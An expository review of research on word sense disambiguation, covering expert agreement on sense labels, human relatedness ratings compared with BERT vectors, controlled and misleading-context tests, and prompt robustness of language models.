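Every score for sense matching depends on a list of senses and on labels that people chose from it. If trained lexicographers pick different senses for the same word in the same sentence, some of a model's errors may be reasonable readings. Researchers have measured how much experts agree. They have also asked people how close two uses of a word are in meaning, without giving them dictionary senses to choose from, and compared the answers with vectors.

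### How often experts agree

Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review 363 test items whose labels GPT-5.5 had disputed. All three chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5 percent of the items, and agreement between any two of them ranged from 46.8 to 59.0 percent. Agreement on ordinary text is probably much higher, because this review covered only disputed items.

Fleiss' kappa is a standard measure of agreement between more than two people that corrects for chance. If $P_o$ is the share of pairs of judgements that agree and $P_e$ the share that would agree by chance, then

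$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here pairs of reviewers agreed 54.4 percent of the time on average, and the agreement expected by chance was below 2 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.537, moderate by convention. The chance figure is so low because the calculation pools the senses of all the words, as if a reviewer might label "week" with a sense of "field". Two reviewers picking at random from each word's own list would agree about 21 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.43.

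Many of the disagreements are understandable. In a report that there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two reviewers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", a basis for belief. The third chose the legal sense because the passage is about a court ruling. Another example is "says" after a quotation from a scientist. WordNet has separate senses for uttering something aloud and stating it as an opinion, and the reviewers could not tell whether the scientist had spoken or written.

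WordNet also lacks some word senses. One sentence expresses a wish that political leaders were "mute", but the only sense offered was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. All three reviewers declined to answer. At least one reviewer declined on 77 of the 363 items.

Philippov and colleagues then regraded the same answers with coarser senses from Glite, a company that is building a dictionary for language learners and employs most of the researchers. The accuracy figures in the table cover the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test.

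| | WordNet senses | Coarser senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.5, accuracy | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy | 64.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, accuracy | 68.1% | 87.3% |

On the full test, where these models score about 95 percent with WordNet's senses, they reach 98.6 or 98.7 percent with the coarser ones.

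Some of this rise is automatic, because merging two senses can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. To measure this, the researchers merged each word's senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. Random merging raised accuracy on the hard items by 9 to 10 points on average, while the real groups raised it by 19 to 22. For kappa the rises were 0.09 and 0.20. So roughly half of the improvement comes from having fewer options, and the rest from merging the particular senses that experts and models confuse. Three public groupings that the researchers had no part in making produced a smaller improvement, raising the three models' average accuracy on the hard items from 66 percent to between 78 and 81 percent.

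With WordNet's senses, a model agreed with a reviewer slightly less than two reviewers agreed with each other (average kappa 0.55 against 0.60). With the coarser senses, both figures were about 0.81. The comparison slightly favours the reviewers, because an item stayed in the test only if at least two of them had agreed on it. The three models agreed with one another far more, at 0.93, which Philippov and colleagues attribute to shared biases. In the phrase "negotiation text", for example, all three models chose the sense of a discussion, while all three reviewers chose the activity of negotiating.

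### Senses for a purpose

The lexicographer Sue Atkins once told a workshop on dictionaries that she didn't believe in word senses. In *I don't believe in word senses*, Kilgarriff (1997) built an argument on that remark. Lexicographers start from citations, which are examples of a word in real text. They cluster citations that are alike in pattern and meaning, and each dictionary sense summarises one cluster. Which citations belong together depends on what the clusters are for, so Kilgarriff concludes that senses exist only relative to a task.

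Linguists have tests for ambiguity, but Kilgarriff objects that they work only in cases that were already clear. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean two fish or two weapons, but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" allows one right hand and one left, so "hand" is merely unspecific. But speakers' intuitions are unclear about whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" could mean that Ellen bought bean plants and Harry bought beans to eat, and the test relies on those same intuitions.

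Grammar sometimes makes such judgements harder to interpret as well. "Disappear" can mean that someone has just gone or that one can't find something. "Martha disappeared and so did Maud" can't combine the two meanings, but that may be because one describes an event and the other a state.

Kilgarriff compared four dictionaries for learners of English, looking for words that they divided into senses differently, and found "bean", "charming" (of a cottage or a host) and "disappear". *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* draws out the practical consequence that there is no prior reason to expect dictionary senses, which were made for various human readers, to suit a computer program.

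The 2026 results fit this argument well. Glite made its coarser senses for a purpose, treating each one as a unit for learners to study. Philippov and colleagues compared several groupings with five professional dictionaries on 100 words. Glite's came closest to the dictionaries' consensus but matched only 76.5 percent. On average, the dictionaries divided a word into 3.2 groups and WordNet divided it into 4.4.

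Homonyms are a problem for the strongest form of the argument. Kilgarriff accepts that "bank" is clearly ambiguous and that "bike" is not, even though different sentences emphasise a bike's moving parts, its frame or its speed. In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe separating the meanings of "bark" as trivial, whereas dividing "run" into senses has taken teams of lexicographers many months.

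Ordinary speakers make a similar distinction. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, asked students how related two uses of a word were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 4 for two uses of one sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different meanings of a homonym. To decide which words were homonyms, they checked whether two large dictionaries gave the meanings separate entries, and the dictionaries disagreed about only one of the 112 words. (The words came from earlier experiments on ambiguity, so they were probably clearer cases than most.)

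Kilgarriff could reply that the two meanings of "bank" are just uses that people would separate for almost any purpose. Which description is right makes little difference for testing vectors. A model that confuses the two meanings of "bank" has made a mistake according to any dictionary, while one that confuses two of WordNet's senses of "say" may only be dividing the word differently.

### Same meaning or different

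The Word-in-Context task doesn't use a list of senses. A program gets two sentences containing the same word and has to decide whether the word means the same in both. Loureiro and Jorge's early entry compared the senses it had assigned to the word in each sentence. Large language models were surprisingly bad at the task at first, and GPT-3 did little better than guessing.

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, suspected that the question itself was part of the problem. In one of their examples, "club" refers to a social or sporting club in one sentence and to a decision-making body in the other. The label is "same" because both are organised groups, but a model's answer of "different" would reflect a real difference. The instructions don't specify how large a difference has to be to count. The task also still depends on dictionaries, because the "same" and "different"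 labels usually come from one.

They tested six open models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Llama 3, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral families. All six are well behind current models. The coarse test had 2,798 pairs of sentences for 20 words with clearly distinct senses, such as "crane" and "spring". The fine test had 1,185 pairs made from WordNet's example sentences and covered 924 words. In both, about half the pairs had the label "same". The researchers ran each test with and without a list of the word's possible senses in the prompt, and with and without asking the model to write out its reasoning first. The table gives the six models' average accuracy in percent.

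| | No list | With list |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse senses, answer only | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Coarse senses, written reasoning | 78.5 | 84.9 |
| Fine senses, answer only | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Fine senses, written reasoning | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The list raised the average by four to six points in every row, but it didn't help every model. When the smallest Mistral model wrote out its reasoning, the list lowered its score on coarse senses from 73.0 to 61.5. Writing out the reasoning helped only with coarse senses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked to explain its judgements about fine senses finds small differences between the sentences and gives them too much weight.

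On the coarse test, with no list and no written reasoning, the models erred mostly by judging same-sense pairs to be different. They answered "different" for 69 percent of all pairs, and were right on 94 percent of the pairs with different senses but only 56 percent of the pairs with the same sense. This pattern would be expected if the models divide meanings more finely than the labels do, but also if they simply prefer to answer "different".

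To decide between these explanations, people reviewed a sample of the errors along with the models' written reasoning. Among 120 errors from the coarse test, they judged that the model had drawn too fine a distinction in 32 and too coarse a one in none. Among 140 errors from the fine test, the counts were 31 and 14. The imbalance on the coarse test is partly expected, because a model that mostly errs by answering "different" has few chances to be too coarse.

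The reviewers also agreed with the model rather than the published label in 39 of the 120 coarse cases and 76 of the 140 fine ones, so more than half of the sampled errors on the fine test may not be errors. On the coarse test, the largest group was 54 cases in which the model gave the word a wrong meaning in at least one sentence. Overly fine distinctions contribute to the errors on that test but are not the main cause.

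It is also unclear why the list helps. It gives the model both the dictionary's sense boundaries and information about what the word can mean. Zhou and colleagues favour the boundaries as the explanation, but acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the two. A list of definitions divided at the wrong level of detail might separate them, since it would supply much of the same information about the word without the right boundaries.

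In a further experiment, the researchers had the models choose a sense for each sentence separately instead of comparing the two sentences directly. They then checked whether the two choices matched. With written reasoning, this raised the smallest Mistral model's score from 61.5 to 82.3 percent, while the largest Llama model, already at about 95, lost nearly two points. The Mistral model evidently could identify the senses but was bad at using them in a comparison.

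Even with the same list and written reasoning, the six models averaged 92.7 percent accuracy when choosing a sense for one sentence and 84.9 percent when comparing two. Zhou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that comparison is harder in itself, but much of it may arise because a comparison usually requires reading both sentences correctly. If each reading is right 92.7 percent of the time and the two are independent, both are right about 86 percent of the time.

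### How close two uses are

The animal and meat senses of "chicken" are closer to each other than the two meanings of "bat" are, but a question with only two possible answers can't capture that difference. Three studies from 2020 and 2021 asked people how close meanings were and compared the results with BERT.

In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) gave each of 105 students a selection from 32 words. For each word, the students saw its WordNet senses with definitions and examples, and arranged them on a screen so that related senses were close together. They placed the furniture and table-setting senses of "table" closer to each other than either was to the sense for a table of data.

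For BERT, the researchers averaged the vectors of each sense's occurrences in SemCor and measured the distances between the averages. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57 between people's distances and BERT's, compared with 0.06 for senses placed at random. A classifier trained on the vectors scored 0.99 out of 1 at telling homonymous senses apart, but only 0.75 on polysemous senses, which people also find close.

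The students could put two WordNet senses almost on top of each other, but they couldn't redraw the boundaries. Averaging over SemCor sentences also leaves in whatever topic words tend to accompany a sense. Trott and Bergen reduced both problems by having people rate short sentences that mostly differ in a single word:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

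Each of the 112 words had four such sentences, which made 672 pairs for 77 students to rate. One student's ratings typically had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the other students' ratings. BERT's cosine distances had a correlation of −0.58 with the average ratings (negative because a larger distance should go with a lower rating), so they matched the average less closely than a typical student's ratings did.

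Dictionary senses predicted the ratings better than the vectors did. The cosines from BERT and the older model ELMo together accounted for 37 percent of the variation in the ratings. Whether two uses had the same dictionary sense and whether the word was a homonym or polysemous together accounted for 66 percent. Combining all of these measures accounted for 71 percent, so the vectors added a little information that the dictionary categories missed. The categories' success counts against a strong reading of Kilgarriff, because people rated uses much as if they belonged to categories, even without a list of senses. But Trott and Bergen had written the sentences to fit two known senses of each word, which gives the categories an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary text.

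The differences between BERT's distances and the ratings also bear on the question of cues. People rated a fruit bat and a furry bat as more alike than the cosines indicated, and the two meanings of a homonym as less alike. This would happen if the vector for "bat" included some information from the word before it, since "fruit" and "furry" have little in common apart from the animal they describe here.

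The two models also did not reliably place the senses of homonyms further apart than those of polysemous words, although BERT did in the study by Nair and colleagues. Trott and Bergen suggest that the results differ because of the sentences used. In SemCor, two meanings of a homonym usually appear in quite different surrounding text, whereas in Trott and Bergen's sentences only one word changes. Some of BERT's apparent sensitivity to homonymy may therefore come from how much of the surrounding text differs.

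### Patterns that repeat across words

Polysemy often follows patterns. "Newspaper" and "magazine" can each refer to an object, its contents or the organisation that publishes it, and someone who knows how these senses relate for one word can guess how they relate for the other. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, tested whether people's ratings and BERT's vectors show this regularity. For 28 nouns, they wrote short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain", and people used a slider to rate how similar the noun's meaning was in each pair of sentences. The analysis used 5,862 ratings. As a baseline, they averaged the word2vec vectors of all the words in each sentence. The table gives average similarities, which can only be compared within a row because each method has its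 own range.

| | Same sense | Polysemy | Homonymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Averaged word2vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

BERT-large ranks the three kinds of pair in the same order as people do, but the averaged static vectors do not. The correlation with people's ratings of individual pairs was 0.69 for BERT-large and 0.21 for word2vec. This is some of the better evidence that BERT does more than add up the neighbouring words, though the baseline is weak because it gives "the" as much weight as "editor".

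Before reporting the 0.69, Haber and Poesio had found a correlation of only 0.21 for the smaller version of BERT in a smaller study. They attribute the change to more data, the removal of some troublesome words, new ratings for noisy items and the addition of homonyms. Homonyms make a high correlation easier to reach, because any method that gives them low similarity gets the bottom of the scale right. The overall figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how well BERT orders the polysemous pairs among themselves.

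BERT only partly reproduced the patterns across words. People's ratings of the sense pairs of "newspaper" had a correlation of 0.89 with their ratings of the matching pairs of "magazine", while the correlation for BERT-large's cosines was 0.65. Across all the groups of words with matching senses, the correlations were 0.53 for people and 0.27 for BERT-large. Clustering BERT's vectors separated senses such as the animal and its meat fairly well, but it consistently put words like "beer" and "milk", which can mean the drink or the container it comes in, in the wrong groups.

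Haber and Poesio also used a less direct measure that didn't require people to think about word meanings. They joined two sentences into one, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and was sued for defamation", and asked people whether the result was acceptable. Average acceptability was 0.83 when both halves used the same sense, 0.64 for polysemous senses and 0.41 for homonyms, so polysemy still falls in the middle when people aren't asked to rate meanings. BERT-large's correlation with these judgements was lower, at 0.55.

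### What ratings add to labels

People's ratings also reflect information that BERT's distances don't capture. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) added ratings of how strongly the words in Trott and Bergen's sentences involve the senses and bodily action. Two uses with very different sensory profiles tended to get low relatedness ratings, and the difference in profiles helped predict those ratings beyond what BERT's distances and the dictionary categories predicted. People may see a wooden bat and the animal as unlike partly because they look and feel different.

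Researchers can ask a model that answers questions for a rating, as well as measure its vectors. Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024) did both in *Lost in Disambiguation*, using Haber and Poesio's sentences. The models' stated ratings agreed moderately with people's but did not correlate with the similarity of the models' own vectors for the word. This may be partly because the sentences begin with the target noun, and a left-to-right model's vector for a word can't reflect what follows it. Haber and Poesio left GPT-2 out of their own study for this reason.

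Matching human judgements is harder than matching dictionary senses because a word's vector must not only fall on the right side of a sense boundary but also be the right distance from other uses of the word, including uses that a dictionary would group under one sense. BERT's vectors partly match these judgements, but they could still be reflecting cues from the surrounding words, since uses that people find close in meaning also tend to occur with similar words.

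## Controlled sentences that separate the word from its context

In ordinary text, a word's sense and the words around it tend to change together, so a vector that reflected only the surrounding words could do well on most of the tests described so far. Researchers can break this link with controlled sentences, either by changing the word while keeping the context or by writing a context that suggests a different sense from the one the word has.

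### Five sentences for each sense

Garcia kept the context and changed the word, using homonyms in English, Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. Each sense has five sentences. These are the ones for "coach":

| | Vehicle | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Target word | We're going to the airport by coach. | That man was appointed as the new coach. |
| Synonym, same context | We're going to the airport by bus. | That man was appointed as the new trainer. |
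| Other meaning, same context | We're going to the airport by bicycle. | That man was appointed as the new president. |
| Target word, new context | ... the coach was badly delayed by roadworks. | She has recently joined the amateur team as coach. |
| Synonym, new context | They had to travel everywhere by bus. | They need a new trainer for the young athletes. |

The first three sentences in each column differ by a single word, and only two of those three words mean the same thing. If the vectors mostly reflected context, they would be nearly the same for all three words.

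Garcia's language experts kept only homonyms with clearly unrelated meanings, which avoids most disputes about fine distinctions between senses. Other native speakers labelled samples of the sentence pairs, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the original ones (kappa = 0.94).

The test works on triples of occurrences. Two of them, $a$ and $b$, have the same sense and the third, $c$, has a different one. The program gets the triple right only if

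$$\cos(a,b)>\cos(a,c)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(a,b)>\cos(b,c)$$

In other words, the two occurrences with the same sense must be the closest pair. A random choice of the closest pair would be right one time in three, and a tie counts as wrong. Garcia ran four experiments:

1. **One word in three contexts.** "Coach" is a vehicle in two sentences and a trainer in the third. Garcia expected static vectors to fail, because all three occurrences have the same vector, and good contextualised vectors to succeed.
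2. **A synonym for each sense.** "Coach" the vehicle should be closer to "bus" than either is to "trainer", with a different context for each word. A model biased towards one sense of "coach", such as the more common one, might fail.
3. **A synonym against the same word.** "Coach" the vehicle should be closer to "bus" than to "coach" the trainer, again in three different contexts. A model that relies on the form of the word will put the two occurrences of "coach" together.
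4. **A different word in a shared context.** "Coach" and "trainer" should be closer to each other than to "president", which appears in the same context as at least one of them. Static vectors might pass, while a model that mixes in too much context will be misled.

### What the English results show

The table gives the share of English triples that each method got right. The words in each triple have the same part of speech, so a method cannot succeed just by telling nouns from verbs. BERT here is the smaller version, and the static vectors come from fastText. The "sentence average" method averages the vectors of all the words in the sentence.

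| Experiment | Triples | BERT, word | BERT, sentence average | Static, word | Static, sentence average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in three contexts | 52 | 0.981 | 0.788 | 0.308 | 0.596 |
| A synonym for each sense | 58 | 0.810 | 0.655 | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| A synonym against the same word | 91 | 0.758 | 0.736 | 0.033 | 0.505 |
| A different word in a shared context | 68 | 0.441 | 0.221 | 0.574 | 0.147 |

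When each triple used one word in three contexts, BERT's vector for that word gave the right answer on 51 of the 52 triples. Averaging the static vectors of the words in each sentence gave the right answer on 31, and random choice would on about 17. The average does much better than chance, so cue words explain part of BERT's success, but BERT does much better than the average.

(The static word vector should score zero here, because three identical vectors always tie. Its 0.308 presumably comes from triples with different forms of the word, such as a singular and a plural, or from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.)

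Averaging is a crude way to use cues, and a method that favoured informative words, as Schütze's did, would probably narrow the gap. The result shows that BERT uses the context far more selectively than an average does. It doesn't show that the vector represents a vehicle, because a vector that reflected only "airport" and "roadworks" might do just as well.

The shared-context experiment removes this possibility, and BERT's score falls to 30 out of 68. The static word vector, which ignores the sentence, scores 39, and random choice would score about 23. Both sentence averages score below chance, with 15 for BERT and 10 for the static vectors, because a shared context makes the wrong pair look alike.

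BERT's word vector scores between methods that depend mostly on the context and one that uses only the word. It contains some information about which word it represents, but also information about the sentence that is unrelated to that word's meaning.

It is safer to conclude that BERT loses nearly all of its advantage over a static vector once the context stops helping than that it does worse. The larger version of BERT got every triple right with one word in three contexts, but scored 0.57 with a shared context, level with the static vector. The difference between 30 and 39 isn't firm evidence that BERT is worse on shared-context triples, because the 68 triples come from only 14 homonyms and many overlap, so a few odd words could account for it.

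### The other three languages

The results in the other languages follow the same pattern. For each experiment, the table compares the word vector from a BERT model for that language with a static method. The static method is the sentence average when one word appears in three contexts, and the static word vector when the context is shared.

| Language | Three contexts: triples | BERT | Static | Shared context: triples | BERT | Static |
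|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 0.981 | 0.596 | 68 | 0.441 | 0.574 |
| Galician | 105 | 0.705 | 0.562 | 135 | 0.422 | 0.526 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 0.854 | 0.610 | 41 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| Spanish | 49 | 0.857 | 0.449 | 59 | 0.441 | 0.814 |

In every language, BERT does better than the static method when the context helps and worse when it doesn't. But the near-perfect score of 0.981 is specific to English. In Galician, BERT leads a plain average of static vectors by only 14 points.

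In these languages, BERT's word vectors also reflected too much of a word's form, so unrelated uses with the same spelling ended up close together. When the choice was between a synonym and the same word in another sense, the vectors scored 0.293 in Galician, 0.378 in Portuguese and 0.409 in Spanish, which is close to chance. BERT's sentence averages did better, scoring from 0.536 to 0.751. Either the form or the context of a word can affect its vector more than the sense does.

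Garcia also traced how the vectors change from layer to layer. In one English example, BERT has to put "match" in "He was watching a football match" closer to another sports match than to a match that someone strikes. It gets this right from the seventh of its 12 layers onwards. But it doesn't bring the same occurrence of "match" close to "game" in another sentence when the alternative is "stadium" in "He was watching a football stadium". (That sentence is rather odd, and it shows how hard it can be to find a word that has a different meaning and still fits the context.)

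### Words that fit the same gap

BERT's low score arguably reflects what it was trained to do rather than a failure to represent meaning. BERT learned by filling in blanks, and "coach", "bus" and "bicycle" all fit the blank in "We're going to the airport by ...". The vector at that position has to make every suitable word fairly probable, so words that fit the same blank should have similar vectors, especially in the last layers. The BERT scores in the tables come from the last four layers. The three words also share some meaning in that sentence, since each is a way of getting to the airport.

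One of Garcia's Galician examples fits this explanation. In its three sentences, someone wrote down, noted or crossed out all the phone numbers. The verbs for "wrote down" and "noted", which mean the same thing, are the closest pair in layers 7 to 11 but not in layer 12, the layer nearest to the model's prediction. A single example is only suggestive, and when Garcia scored each layer separately in the shared-context experiment, the static vectors still did better in most cases.

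The reply explains the result, but if vectors are close because similar words could fill the same gap, then closeness measures what fits the gap, which is broader than meaning. "President" fits the gap in "That man was appointed as the new ..." as well as "trainer" does. Two occurrences of "coach" in the vehicle sense may likewise be close because the same words would fit both gaps. Closeness will usually give the right answer in natural text, since words that fit the same gaps often have related meanings.

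A more modest version of the reply is that cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a shared context can hide a difference between words that a trained classifier might still find. Garcia's scores measure this overall similarity, which matters for clustering and nearest-neighbour sense matching, but they don't set a limit on what can be recovered from the vectors.

In *AM2iCo*, Liu, Ponti and colleagues (2021) used the same idea in a larger test, in which a program decides whether two words in context have the same meaning. They took pairs with the answer "yes" and marked a different word in one of the texts as the target. For example, in a passage that mentions both Apollo and NASA, the target changes from "Apollo" to "NASA". The text stays the same, but the answer becomes "no". A program that used only the context would still answer "yes". The new target always belongs to the same Wikipedia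 category as the original, so knowing the rough topic doesn't help either. Such items make up about a quarter of the test.

### Joining a sentence to its opposite

If BERT's vector for a word reflects its context, adding a sentence that uses the word in another sense should move the vector towards that sense. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, tested this by joining pairs of sentences with "and" and giving BERT the result. They used 25,096 pairs from SemCor, including one that contrasted "went to London" with "went prone on his stomach".

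For each sense they had the average of BERT's vectors for its occurrences. They measured how close the vector $v$ of an occurrence was to the average for its own sense, $m_{\text{own}}$, compared with the average for the other sense, $m_{\text{other}}$:

$$r=\frac{\cos(v,m_{\text{own}})}{\cos(v,m_{\text{other}})}$$

A ratio below 1 means the vector is closer to the wrong sense. In BERT's last layer, the average ratio was 1.43 for separate sentences and 1.28 for joined ones. Joining the sentences raised the share of occurrences closer to the wrong sense from 2.43 to 8.23 percent. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratio.

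No reader would think that the man went prone to London, so the second half of the sentence should have no effect on the first "went". Coenen and colleagues conclude that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". The vectors did shift, but that wording overstates the effect, because more than 90 percent of them stayed closer to the correct sense.

The random sentence is also a limited control. It rules out added length alone as the cause of the shift. But a random sentence favours neither sense of "went", so it could change the vector a lot and leave the ratio the same. The experiment does not show what moves the vector towards the other sense. It might be cue words such as "stomach", or the second "went", whose own vector already reflects that sense. Replacing the second "went" with a synonym would help to separate these two explanations.

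Coenen and colleagues also trained a linear transformation to bring out differences between senses and applied it to the vectors. The error rates barely changed, at 2.27 percent for separate sentences and 7.31 percent for joined ones. So the added sentence also shifts the parts of the vector that relate to sense.

### Adjectives that suggest the wrong sense

Context can mislead even within a single sentence. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) begins with the example "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". Google Translate translated "spring" as "Quelle", a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly used "Frühling", the season. Translation is a convenient test because German often has a different word for each meaning of an English homonym, so the output shows which meaning the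 system used.

Emelin and colleagues suspected that translation systems rely on which words have occurred together in their training text. They measured how strongly a sentence $S$ favours a meaning $m$ of the ambiguous word by averaging over the words in the sentence:

$$\text{bias}(S,m)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w\in S}\text{count}(w,m)$$

Here $\text{count}(w,m)$ is the number of times $w$ occurred in training with the ambiguous word in meaning $m$. In film subtitles, "hot" and "water" often appear with "spring" when it means a source of water, while "summer" and "winter" often appear with it when it means the season. The bias towards the strongest wrong meaning minus the bias towards the correct one measures how misleading a sentence is.

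They trained three kinds of translation system, one of them a transformer, on subtitles and again on news. The measure predicted errors well in all six cases. About 85 percent of the time, a sentence that a system translated wrongly was more misleading than one it translated correctly. Sentence length made no difference. On randomly chosen sentences, the systems picked the right meaning up to 96 percent of the time. On the 3,000 most misleading sentences from each kind of text, the transformer did best, picking the right meaning 77 to 82 percent of the time.

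Part of this drop comes from rare meanings. A common meaning occurs in more training sentences, so it has higher counts with all kinds of words. As a result, the sentences that count as misleading are often those where the correct meaning is uncommon. When Emelin and colleagues made another set by picking the rarest meanings, it shared 73 percent of its sentences with the misleading set for subtitles and 64 percent for news.

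Their second experiment is closer to a controlled test because it adds or replaces only one adjective in sentences that a system had translated correctly. In a sentence about a driver who opens the boot of a car, adding "large" made the system translate "boot" as footwear. In another, about musicians who had worked the bugs out of their songs, "nasty" made it translate "bugs" as insects. These changes do not mislead a reader, since a car's boot can be large.

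Even among the 10,000 altered sentences that looked most likely to work for each kind of text, the adjective changed the translated meaning in only 4.6 to 24.4 percent of cases, depending on the system, so most correct translations stayed correct. Two bilingual judges, who had to choose between two meanings, made errors on 11.2 percent of the altered sentences and 11.5 percent of the unaltered misleading ones, so the adjectives evidently didn't make the task harder for people. But the judges made enough errors to suggest that some sentences were unclear or had faulty reference translations. A few of the altered sentences were also strange, such as those with a "vampire" bat in a sports context.

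Emelin and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same text with the same settings, changing only its random starting values. Of the altered subtitle sentences that caused errors in at least one of the two systems, only 25 percent caused errors in both. For news, the figure was 12 percent. If the counts alone determined the errors, the same sentences should have caused errors in both systems. Cues in the training text make certain errors more likely, but chance differences in training seem to determine which ones a system makes.

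In 2024, Ballout and colleagues released *Fool Me If You Can*, a dataset that uses misleading adjectives to test language models on homonyms. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) describes the dataset's four sets of sentences. The first has ordinary contexts, and the second adds adjectives that support the correct sense. The third replaces these with adjectives that fit the opposite sense, and the fourth has newly written, natural sentences whose context conflicts with the expected meaning. In a sentence about a player swinging a bat, "wooden" would support the correct sense and "furry" would be misleading.

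The supporting and misleading versions of a sentence differ only in the adjective, so any drop in a model's score between them must come from the adjective. The natural sentences are needed too, because human readers would also hesitate over a baseball player with a furry bat. The 2026 study used the dataset to test small reasoning models and deliberately didn't train them on it. This was sensible, because a model trained on misleading sentences could learn to discount the adjective without getting better at working out the sense. Larger models from 2024 and 2025 were still prone to choosing the wrong sense when the context contained misleading information.

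### Changing the question instead of the sentence

Errors can also come from how the question is presented. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RoDEval*, left each sentence unchanged and varied the order of the definitions and the prompt format. They counted a word as disambiguated only if the model chose the correct definition for every occurrence of the word in each of four arrangements. These limited the correct definition to the first one, two, three or four places in the list, respectively.

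| Model | Ordinary score | Words right every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The second column has to be somewhat lower, because one error disqualifies a word. But the drop for the smallest model is so large that many of its correct answers must have depended on where the definition was placed. GPT-4o's overall accuracy typically varied by two or three points between arrangements and formats, but the lower share of words it got right every time suggests that some individual answers still changed.

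These results are about the reliability of prompted answers. They provide no evidence that the models follow misleading cues in the sentence, and they compare models with one another, not with people. The problem seems much smaller in newer models, since changing the order of the definitions hardly affected those Philippov and colleagues tested.

Prompting a model can also understate the information in its vectors. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous, then changed one word at a time. On sentences built around ambiguous words, the models were right 27 to 49 percent of the time, partly because they tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. Yet linear classifiers trained on the internal vectors of two of the models detected ambiguity with at least 90 percent accuracy.

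That contrast is less striking than it sounds. The classifiers worked on 142 variations of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", which is grammatically ambiguous because either the man or the woman may have the telescope. Whether a variation counts as ambiguous depends mostly on its last noun, since binoculars can be used to see someone but a book can't. The classifiers did best on the vectors for that noun and for the punctuation after it. They may have learned to recognise optical instruments, which they could also do from static vectors. Another limitation is that the study tests whether a model can spot an ambiguity, and a model might fail at that and still choose the right sense when the context makes it clear.

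### Short stories with indirect clues

Another way to make cue words less useful is to put the evidence in a story. A task in the 2026 SemEval competition uses stories in which one sentence contains a homonym and could be read either way. Three or four sentences come before it, and sometimes a final sentence follows. The clues to the intended sense are indirect, so a program can't rely on a telling word next to the homonym. The program is given one possible sense and has to predict how plausible people rated it, from 1 to 5. Five people rated each item.

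*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry. The table gives results on the 942 test items for models with no training on the task and no solved examples in the prompt. The first score is the Spearman correlation with people's average ratings. The second is the share of predictions within one standard deviation of that average.

| Model | Correlation | Within one standard deviation |
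|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.674 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.642 | 66.7% |
| Gemma 4B | 0.232 | 51.9% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.031 | 41.4% |

GPT-4o followed people's judgements fairly closely, and adding solved examples raised its correlation only to between 0.746 and 0.755. The smallest models did poorly. Qwen's predictions had almost no relation to the ratings, though training on the task raised its correlation to 0.491. A method that counted associations between single words would struggle with these stories, so GPT-4o's result is some evidence that it combines information across sentences. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a story's general topic, such as a sports club, can still favour one sense of a word.

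The correlation is the more informative of the two scores. The other counts almost any moderate answer as correct when the five raters disagree, because the standard deviation is then large. If they give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and a prediction of 2, 3 or 4 is acceptable. Such items are common. Sumanathilaka and colleagues classed 1,088 of the training stories as ambiguous for people, compared with 1,192 on which the raters largely agreed. Their models also did worse on the ambiguous stories, so part of the remaining gap may reflect differences between people more than errors by the models.

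The story task does not compare matched supporting and misleading versions of the same sentence, so it can't show how easily misleading context causes a strong model to make mistakes. The strongest models in these experiments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also two years old. Navigli's recent survey, *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, finds that the best language models now match specialised systems but still have systematic weaknesses, including with a word's less common senses.

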